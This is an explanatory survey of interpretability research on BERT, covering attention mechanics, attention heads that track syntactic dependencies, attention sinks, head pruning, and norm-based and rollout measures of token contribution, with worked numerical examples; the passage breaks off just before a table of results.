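# What BERT attends to: word order, syntax and compositionality in fine-tuned language models

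## How BERT works and how it is fine-tuned to judge sentiment

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented it in two sizes in *BERT*. Researchers who study how such networks work usually study the smaller one, BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

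Researchers turn BERT into a sentiment classifier by adding a small layer and training the model on labelled examples. It then labels each sentence "positive" or "negative". Film reviews are a popular test case because one small word can reverse the verdict. For example, "The film was not good" is negative even though it contains a positive adjective. A classifier that labels it correctly may have combined "not" with "good", as a human reader does, or it may only have learned that "not" is common in bad reviews. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy on ordinary reviews, so they look inside the network.

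BERT is far weaker than the strongest language models of 2026, which are decoders that produce text one token at a time. BERT is an encoder: it processes a whole text at once, in both directions, and outputs vectors. Encoders are still used because they take little compute to run and perform well for their size, as *Bekko Embedding* (2026) points out. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) list current uses that include search, filtering training data for larger models, and reward modelling (scoring a model's answers during its training). Newer encoders have also overtaken the original. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, Park and colleagues report a score of 84.7 for BERT-base and 89.5 for their own model of similar size. They found that encoders stop improving on such tasks after one or two trillion tokens of training text, while decoders keep improving. But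 *NeoMME* (2026) reports that, with the same size, data and training recipe, encoders do better at classification and search, and decoders do better at generation.

BERT has aged better as an object of study. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, ran their main analysis on BERT-base and repeated it on four other models. Two of those, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, belong to the BERT family, which also includes RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

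### From words to vectors

Before BERT can process "The film was not good", a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole but splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". It also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. The sentence becomes seven tokens: [CLS], the, film, was, not, good, [SEP].

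BERT then gives each token a starting vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three vectors learned in training. One represents the token itself, one its position in the text, and one the segment it belongs to, which matters only when the input is a pair of texts. The position vector is needed because attention has no built-in way to represent word order. Without it, "good" would get the same vector wherever it stood in the sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, the design BERT uses, added position information for this reason.

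[CLS] starts with the same vector for every text, because its token, position and segment are always the same. Any information about the film that this vector gains as it passes through the network must come from the other tokens.

### Attention, with a small example

The seven vectors pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each one determines how much information flows from each token to every other token.

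A head multiplies every incoming vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value for each token, 64 numbers apiece in BERT-base. To update the token "good", the head takes the dot product of the query of "good" with the key of every token (multiply the numbers pairwise, then add up). It divides each result by the square root of the key's length, here √64 = 8. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and the head's output for "good" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For token i the weight on token j is

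aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k a key, d the length of a key, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens m. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In an invented example with three tokens, each query and key has four numbers, so √d = 2, and each value has two. The query of "good" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

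| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| not | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, −2) |
| good | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 3) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. About two thirds of the attention from "good" goes to "not". The output is 0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, −2) + 0.090 × (1, 3), or roughly (0.34, −1.06). The second number is 3 in the value of "good" but negative in the output, because "not" contributes most to the sum. If the value of "not" were (0, 0), it would contribute nothing to the output, even with the same weight of 0.665.

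Without the division by √d, the weight on "not" would be 0.87 instead of 0.665. Dot products grow as keys get longer, and softmax then tends to give nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves almost no signal for training.

A head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so our seven tokens yield 49 weights per head and 7,056 across BERT-base. A picture of "good" attending to "not" therefore shows one weight picked from thousands.

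### From the first layer to a verdict

The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by one more matrix. It then adds the result to the vector that came in. This addition, called a residual connection, means that the layer amends a token's vector instead of replacing it, and the original information can pass directly to higher layers. A normalisation step then keeps the numbers in a steady range.

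Each vector then passes through a feed-forward network, which expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it back. This network also has a residual connection and a normalisation step. It processes each position separately, with the same parameters, so tokens exchange information only through attention. This is largely why attention weights seem a promising place to look for grammar. After a few layers, though, the vector at the position of "good" is contextual, meaning that it also contains information from "not", "film" and the other tokens, and later attention heads work on these mixed vectors.

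The classifier on top of BERT uses only the final vector of [CLS]. It multiplies those 768 numbers by a small matrix with one row per label to get two scores. Suppose they are 2.0 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive". Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08, so the model classifies the text as negative.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT is trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs only plain text. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia. The main task is to predict hidden words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT predicts each one from the context on both sides. For "The film was not ___", BERT assigns probabilities across its whole vocabulary, and training adjusts all its parameters to raise the probability of the true word. The word has to be hidden because,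 in a network that runs in both directions, information about a visible word could reach its own prediction through neighbouring words, making the task trivial.

Of the tokens BERT is trained to predict, 80% are replaced with a special mask token, 10% are replaced with a random word and 10% are left unchanged. The mask token never appears when the model is used later, so a network that had only learned to handle masks would be poorly prepared. Because any ordinary word might be a random replacement, BERT also has to keep a context-based vector for every token.

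In a second task, BERT learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. This task seems to have mattered little for sentiment, since a version of BERT-base trained without it scored 92.6% instead of 92.7% on the development set of the film-review task. RoBERTa was later trained without passage prediction and on roughly ten times more data, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

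BERT receives no grammatical labels during pre-training, so any syntax researchers find in it is a by-product of learning to predict missing words and whether one sentence follows another.

Fine-tuning, the second stage, starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues training on labelled examples of one task. For two-way sentiment, the only new parameters are the 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers in the classifier's matrix, but training adjusts all 110 million. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. In the example above, that is about 0.08 if the sentence is negative and 2.6 if it is positive, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Devlin and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, in batches of 32, and report that each of their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware.

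BERT-base reached 93.5% on the film-review test set, compared with 93.2% for the best earlier system, a smaller gain than it made on other tasks. Its bidirectional design also made little difference here. A comparable model in which each token could attend only to the tokens on its left scored 92.1% on the development set, half a point below BERT trained without the second pretraining task. On a question-answering task, the same restriction lowered the score by about ten points.

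### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

The film reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They built it to study compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. They took 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, used a parser to divide each into nested phrases, and paid online workers to rate all 215,154 phrases.

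Three people rated the sentiment of each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. They saw the phrases in random order so the rest of the sentence would not influence their ratings. Most ratings were at a few marked positions, and Socher and colleagues merged the scale into five classes, from very negative through neutral to very positive.

The treebank's phrase labels make it unusual. In "not very good", "not" and "very" are neutral, "good" is positive, "very good" is more positive, and the full phrase is negative. Researchers can therefore check a model at each step as the words combine. The labels also show that "not" does not simply reverse sentiment. A film that is "not terrible" is less bad than a terrible one, but not necessarily good.

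People usually fine-tune BERT on SST-2, a simplified version of SST that drops the neutral class and merges the other four into positive and negative. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in their benchmark, *GLUE*, and describe it as using only sentence-level labels. But TensorFlow's dataset catalogue counts 67,349 training examples, while SST has only 6,920 non-neutral training sentences, so most of the examples must be shorter phrases. The validation and test sets, with 872 and 1,821 items, match SST's counts of full sentences. A Stanford course handout also describes allowing phrases in training but only full sentences in testing. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 has therefore been trained directly on tens of thousands of labelled phrases, so its success with a phrase like "not good" need not reflect a general ability to combine words.

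SST-2 accuracy may be a weaker measure of how well a model combines word meanings than one would hope. Socher and colleagues tested a Naive Bayes classifier, which ignores word order, and it classified 81.8% of full sentences correctly in the two-class version. Their own model, which builds a vector for each phrase along the parse tree, reached 85.4%. BERT reaches 93.5%, so a method that ignores word order can achieve most of BERT's improvement over random guessing.

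### Dependency trees

The trees in SST group words into phrases. Much of the research on syntax in BERT instead uses dependency trees, which link every word except one, the root, directly to another word, its governor. Linguists also call the governor a "head", but this is unrelated to attention heads.

In "The film was not good", the root is "good". It governs the subject "film", the linking verb "was" and the negation "not", and "film" governs "the", so the five words have four links. The Stanford scheme, which many of these studies follow, makes the adjective the root rather than the linking verb. Words that are adjacent in the sentence may not be linked in the tree. "Film" and "was" are not linked, for example, while "film" and "good" are linked despite the two words between them.

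Researchers score a guessed tree by the share of links it gets right. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) counts a link only if it joins the right two words and points in the right direction. The undirected version (UUAS) ignores direction. Neither score depends on the type of link, such as subject or negation. Suppose a guess has "good" governing "was", "not" and "the", and "the" governing "film". The links from "good" to "was" and "not" are right. The link between "the" and "film" joins the right words but points the wrong way, and the link between "good" and "the" is wrong. The guess scores 50% on UAS and 75% on UUAS, so figures on the two scales can't be compared directly.

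Both should be compared with a simple baseline. The rule "every word depends on the next word" also gets two of our four links right, though it uses no information about grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that a rule of this sort scores 26 UAS on newspaper sentences.

### Attending, encoding, using, explaining

The claim that BERT "knows" that "not" belongs to "good" could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

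- BERT attends to the link if some head gives "not" a high weight when it updates "good"; the evidence is the weights themselves, over many sentences and against a simple baseline.
- BERT encodes the link if a probe, a small model trained on the frozen network's vectors, can recover it in sentences that were not in the probe's training data.
- BERT uses the link if removing or altering that information inside the network changes the output.
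- Attention explains the verdict if the weights are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced this output; an explanation that merely convinces a human reader is plausible, which is a weaker property.

The baseline in the first of these matters even for our toy sentence, because "not" comes right before "good". A head that always attends to the previous token would look just like a negation detector here, and BERT has heads that favour the previous token.

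None of the four guarantees the next. A probe may recover a link that the classifier never uses. A high attention weight may also have little effect. *What Does BERT Look At?* found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], and that small changes to those weights hardly alter BERT's word predictions.

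## Which words BERT's attention heads attend to

Much of what researchers know about BERT's attention weights comes from *What Does BERT Look At?*, by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues. They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, without fine-tuning it, and recorded the weights of all 144 heads. Each passage had at most 128 tokens from two consecutive paragraphs, with a [SEP] token after each paragraph. They also compared the weights with grammatical annotations of newspaper sentences, and found that certain heads picked out the grammatically related word far more often than a rule based on word order would. It is less clear whether BERT uses those heads to process grammar, and later experiments have had mixed results.

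### Neighbouring words and [SEP]

Much of the attention has little to do with grammar. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, on average give more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five heads in layers 1 to 6 give more than half to the next one. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their output is roughly an average over the passage. In the last layer, [CLS] attends about as broadly as if it divided its attention equally among 49 tokens. That fits its role in pre-training, where BERT uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether the second passage follows the first.

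[SEP] receives the largest share of BERT's attention, including more than half of it in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly, [SEP] would receive about 1/64, since it occurs twice in a passage of 128 tokens. Some heads in the earliest layers attend heavily to [CLS], and some in the last layers attend heavily to full stops and commas.

In these heads, the [SEP] tokens give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. Clark and colleagues therefore doubt that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, since it would have to attend to the passage's words to do so. They suggest instead that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. A head's weights always sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even if no word in the text is relevant. In head 8-10 (the tenth head in layer 8), for example,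 direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

To test the idea, they calculated the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Attention to [SEP] becomes high at layer 5, and from that layer upwards the gradients for [SEP] are very small. This supports the no-op reading, but a gradient only describes small changes, so it can't show what would happen if a head had to move all of its [SEP] attention to ordinary words.

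Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, studied the output of such heads in a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found heads that give nearly all their attention to [SEP], full stops and commas. The value vectors of those tokens are small, so the head's output is close to zero and the residual connection passes the existing vector on almost unchanged.

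They also traced a side effect. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head needs extreme scores to push the other weights close to it, and training produces extreme numbers elsewhere in the network to create those scores. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore trained new BERT models with a "clipped" softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

clipped softmax(x) = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

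With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every attention weight below about 0.03 becomes exactly zero. The largest activation in the network fell from about 735 to 20, and the model predicted words slightly better than before. The no-op hypothesis predicts this result, because heads can now easily output almost nothing.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other Transformers and named it the "attention sink". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and treats BERT's attention to [SEP] as an early case. In decoders, the sink is usually the first token. Some recent models, such as Qwen3-Next, reduce the effect with gates that can shut off a head's output. The no-op hypothesis is one of several explanations for sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks stop information from different tokens from mixing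 too much. The two accounts seem compatible, since a head that puts its weight on a near-zero value vector also mixes in little from other tokens.

### Scoring a head as a parser

To compare attention with grammar, Clark and colleagues used *Wall Street Journal* sentences with Stanford dependency trees. They treated each head as a parser that needs no training. The head's prediction for each word is the other word to which it gives the most weight. In "The film was not good", a head identifies the subject correctly if "film" gives more weight to "good" than to "the", "was" or "not". They also scored the reverse direction, in which the governor attends to its dependent.

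BERT splits about 8% of words into several tokens, so when scoring the heads, Clark and colleagues added up the attention going to the pieces of a word and averaged the attention coming from them. They also left out [CLS] and [SEP]. If a head gives 95% of its attention to [SEP], its prediction is therefore based on the other 5%, although they report that this choice made little difference for most heads.

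The baseline for each relation is the best fixed offset, such as "the governor is always the next word" or "the governor is two words to the left". The table gives results for some of the relations, with invented examples.

| Relation | Example (dependent → governor) | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the → film | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | film → saw | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
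| Passive auxiliary | was → released | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | her → film | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | film → in | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | film → ended | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective | good → film | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun in a compound | film → festival | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

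A head's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the fixed offset's. The best head for verb particles is right 99.1% of the time, but the fixed offset is right 91.4% of the time because a particle nearly always comes right after its verb. For nouns in compounds, the best head barely beats the fixed offset. For direct objects, determiners and objects of prepositions, the best heads beat it by more than 40 points. No head does well on all relations, and Clark and colleagues say that individual heads don't capture dependency structure as a whole.

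The heads don't always match linguists' annotation conventions. In "the film's ending", the standard annotation links "film" to "ending", while head 7-6 links "'s" to "ending". The 80.5% accuracy for possessives counts the head's link as correct.

Given a mention of a person or thing, head 5-4 picks an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time. A rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word is right 52% of the time, and a small rule-based system is right 69% of the time.

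### Combining the heads

Since different heads match different relations, Clark and colleagues also trained a probe that combines them. It estimates the probability that word i is the governor of word j:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ aᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ aᵏⱼᵢ) )

Here aᵏᵢⱼ is the weight that head k gives to word j when it updates word i, and aᵏⱼᵢ is the weight in the other direction. The probe learns only wₖ and uₖ, two numbers for each of the 144 heads. It scored 61 UAS, compared with 26 for the next-word rule.

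In a second version, the importance of each head depends on the two words. If they are "the" and "cat", for example, the probe can rely mainly on head 8-11, which specializes in determiners. The numbers wₖ and uₖ are learned functions of the two words' GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context. This raised the score to 77.

Some of that improvement might come from the words themselves, so Clark and colleagues ran two comparisons. A small network given the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, scored 58. The word-sensitive probe scored only 30 on a BERT whose layers had random weights. The 30 is less informative because this probe uses the word vectors only to decide how much each head counts, so it can't predict from the words alone when the attention weights are useless. The 58 is the fairer comparison, and BERT's attention adds 19 points to what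 words and distances provide.

The probe learned from annotated trees, so it shows that the attention weights as a whole encode much of the syntax, but not that any individual head computes it.

### Larger and newer models

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues repeated the single-head test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 heads each. They used a treebank with a different annotation scheme and ignored the direction of links, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also tested a BERT-large with random weights as a control.

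| Relation | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Random BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The pattern is the same, with large gains for determiners and objects and small ones for adjectives and adverbs. RoBERTa's heads match the relations less well than BERT's, although RoBERTa does better on many language tasks. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that a model can do well without heads that match these relations closely.

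Htut and colleagues also checked whether any single head contains a whole tree. They treated a head's weights as the strengths of all possible links between words and used a standard algorithm to find the strongest set of links that forms a tree. Even though they gave the algorithm the correct root, in most layers the resulting trees were only slightly more accurate than those made by linking each word to its neighbour. They concluded that some of BERT's heads specialise in certain relations, but none parses whole sentences.

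These head-by-head results may not carry over to newer encoders. BERT adds position information to each token's starting vector, while DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT introduce it in the attention calculation, so their heads may specialize differently. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* covers both newer models, but its results come from probing word vectors rather than attention heads.

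### Luck, word order and parts of speech

A head may beat its baseline for reasons other than grammar, of which luck is the easiest to rule out. For each relation, Clark and colleagues report the best of 288 candidates (144 heads, each tested in both directions). If every candidate had a true accuracy of 50% and the relation occurred 1,000 times in the test sentences, the best would still score about 54% or 55% by chance. Selection could explain the 0.2-point lead over the baseline for compounds, but not the 47-point lead for direct objects. Htut and colleagues' results for a random network support this. They chose its best heads in the same way, and none scored above 22.2% on any of 15 relations.

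Word order is a more serious problem, because comparing a head with a fixed offset doesn't rule out more flexible shortcuts. For direct objects, "attend to the nearest verb on the left" finds the governor in both "saw the film" and "saw the long and very dull film". This shortcut requires information about parts of speech but not a syntax tree, and no fixed offset can match it because the distance to the verb varies. We can't tell from head 8-10's 86.8% accuracy whether it does more than this. Testing that requires sentences in which the nearest verb on the left isn't the object's governor.

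### Sentences with a distractor noun

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, built such sentences. In "the cat near the dogs does sleep", the verb "does" agrees with "cat", but "dogs" is closer. They generated 10,000 sentences of each type and measured how BERT-base divides the verb's attention between the two nouns. Their "confusion score" for a layer is

confusion = −log₂ (attention to the subject / attention to all candidate nouns)

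where the attention is the average over the layer's 12 heads. The score is 0 if only the subject gets attention, and 1 if the two nouns get equal amounts. If "does" gave 0.06 to "cat" and 0.03 to "dogs", the subject's share would be two thirds and the score 0.58.

| Sentence | Mean confusion score |
|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 |
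| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 |

These scores correspond to a share of only about 51% to 57% for the subject. The small differences between them make grammatical sense. A distractor attracts less attention when it differs from the subject in number, and less when it's inside a relative clause, where human speakers also find distractors less troublesome. Confusion falls by about 0.06 per layer. Since the distractor is always the closer noun, attention based on closeness alone would give scores above 1.

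BERT does worse on reflexive pronouns. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" cannot grammatically refer to "prince", yet the mean score is 0.99. Reading experiments suggest that such nouns hardly distract people.

The results show that BERT's attention as a whole favours the right noun only slightly, but they don't rule out specialist heads. Because the score is averaged over heads, it could still be close to 1 if one head in a layer reliably found the subject and the other eleven did something else.

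The vectors gave a clearer result. Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the main auxiliary verb from its vector alone, using sentences such as "the cat will sleep", where the main auxiliary is also the first one. They then tested it on sentences such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the main auxiliary comes second. The classifier was almost always right with vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base. A similar classifier for subject nouns failed on possessives such as "the queen's bee can sting", so the vectors don't represent every structure this clearly.

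### Removing heads

If BERT depends on a head, removing it should lower accuracy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then set the output of selected heads to zero without further training. Removing most heads individually had little effect. Removing all but the best head in any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 points, which was not statistically significant.

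To remove heads from the whole network at once, they ranked them by an estimate of how strongly the loss depends on each head's output:

Iₕ = E | Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x) |

Here Attₕ(x) is the output of head h for the input x, L is the loss, and E is the average over examples. When the lowest-ranked heads were removed first, BERT could lose 40% of its heads without noticeable harm. On SST-2, the film-review task, it could lose up to 60%, or about 86 of its 144 heads.

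This makes it risky to infer a head's importance from what it attends to, but it doesn't show that the specialist heads contribute nothing, because Michel and colleagues ranked heads by importance without checking which ones matched grammatical relations. Redundancy also makes the effect of removing a single head hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns, and if two heads have the same function, removing either one may change very little.

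Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, sorted heads by function, though in a translation model rather than BERT. They called a head "positional" if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and "syntactic" if it identifies some syntactic relation with accuracy at least 10% higher than the best fixed offset. They then gave each of the encoder's 48 heads a gate that could switch it off, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the heads lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points from about 29.6.

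The positional and syntactic heads survived longest, along with one that attends to rare words. When 17 heads were left, they still performed every function that Voita and colleagues had identified, which is good evidence that the functions are useful for translation. But as the number of heads fell further, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well, so a function can be important without depending on the head that originally performed it.

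More recent work also suggests that the idea of one head per relation is too simple. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a single head can serve several relations. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why so many heads are expendable. In its simplified model, a network with H heads and F features to detect can lose about H − F heads with little harm, because roughly one head per feature is enough.

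### Redirecting attention and retraining

Removing a head takes away everything it does, but Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, changed only where the heads attend. In GPT-2 small, an early decoder, they chose four heads that earlier researchers had identified, using Voita's 10% criterion, as linking verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced all four to attend only to "window" when updating "is". If GPT-2 relies on these heads to find the subject, it should then assign a higher probability to a word like "dusty" than to a word like "amused".

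They measured this on a scale where 1 means that the model predicts as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 as if "window" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the heads have some influence, but the model still favoured the true subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting the subject heads in 12% of the resampled comparisons on this measure, and in 3.5% on a second measure that covered all possible next words. The subject heads therefore stood out clearly only on the second measure. The experiment covers one relation in 48 short sentences, and a decoder may differ from BERT.

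Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) had already trained BERT-base from scratch with different random starting points and found that heads matching grammatical relations appear within a short window of training. Soon afterwards, the model improves sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

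To test for cause and effect, they trained further models with a term added to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, j runs over the dependents of word i, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative λ rewards it. The sharp improvement in grammar did not occur when the penalty was applied throughout training. This is the best evidence that this kind of attention is important in BERT. The pruning studies could not have provided it because they only tested finished models.

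More of this attention isn't always better, though. Rewarding it throughout training helped the model early on but made it worse later, while penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a time. Among normally trained models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how well the heads match grammatical relations and how well the model handles grammar. The penalty also discourages attention between related words in every head, so it may block information that BERT needs whether or not particular heads specialise in passing it on.

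## How much an attended word contributes to the result

A token's contribution is how much it affects a result, such as a head's output, a vector several layers later or the model's classification of a film review. This contribution can differ widely from the token's attention weight. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate it from the weight, but all of them leave out part of the network.

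### Large weights on short vectors

A large weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output in a form that separates the two factors:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

The norm-based measure of token j's contribution is ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of the weighted vector. Here xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The function f turns xⱼ into a value vector, then applies the head's part of the matrix that combines the 12 heads.

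Suppose a head updates "good" with these invented numbers:

| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| not | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| film | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

[SEP] gets more than five times the weight of "not" but contributes about a quarter as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages from *What Does BERT Look At?* and found that [SEP] contributes little despite its large attention weights. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector f(x) is −0.69, so the vector tends to be shorter where the weight is larger. For ordinary words, the correlation is only −0.06. This supports the interpretation of attention to [SEP] as a no-op.

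Rarer words also tend to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's average attention weight has almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). A plot of the attention weights would therefore not show most of the difference in how much "the" and "dull" contribute to the result.

In translation, researchers can compare a model's word alignments with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer of a German-to-English Transformer, choosing the source word with the largest attention weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, while choosing the one with the largest norm gave 25.0%.

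Measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector doesn't account for direction. If two tokens contribute (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each vector has length 2, but their sum is zero. The measure also describes only one layer, and after the first layer, the vectors that a head attends to already mix information from several tokens.

### Positions that hold more than one word

A contextual vector accumulates information from other tokens, a process researchers call token mixing. A head in layer 8 that attends to the position of "good" may therefore also draw on information from "not" or "film".

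Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing with gradients. For each contextual vector eⱼ, they calculated how sensitive it is to each input vector xᵢ and turned the sensitivities into shares:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Across 408 sentence pairs run through BERT-base, each position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% of the result at that position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

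Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original token 93% of the time by training a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then finding the nearest input vector in the same text. A vector can evidently depend mostly on its context and still hold enough information to identify its original word. It is therefore reasonable to label a position in a late layer "good", but what a head takes from that position may have come from other words.

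### Attention rollout and attention flow

To trace attention back to the input words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combined the weights of all layers. They first averaged the heads in each layer to get one matrix A, with a row for each token being updated. They then allowed for the residual connection by averaging A with the identity matrix I. Attention rollout is the product of these matrices over the L layers:

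R = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A₂ + I) · ½(A₁ + I)

A network with two tokens and two layers is enough to show how this works. Each cell below gives the weight on "not", then the weight on "good".

| Updated token | A₁ | ½(A₁ + I) | A₂ | ½(A₂ + I) | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78, 0.22 |
| good | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.36, 0.64 |

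In layer 2, the attention weight from "good" to "not" is only 0.2, but the rollout value is 0.36. Rollout adds the contributions of the two paths by which information from "not" can reach the final vector of "good". The information can move to the position of "good" in layer 1 and stay there, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or it can stay at the position of "not" in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

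Attention flow uses the same network of paths but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and a standard algorithm finds the largest total flow between two points. The two paths from "not" to the final "good" carry 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.4 in total. The flow from "good" to itself is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The algorithm calculates each flow separately, so the values needn't sum to 1. It is also slow, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. *AtMan* (2023) reports that attention flow takes too much computation for large language models.

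Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods with two other estimates of a word's importance. One was the gradient. The other, blank-out, replaces a word with an "unknown" token and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. They mainly tested a small six-layer Transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They also tested a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. The table gives average rank correlations for the attention of [CLS] in the last layer.

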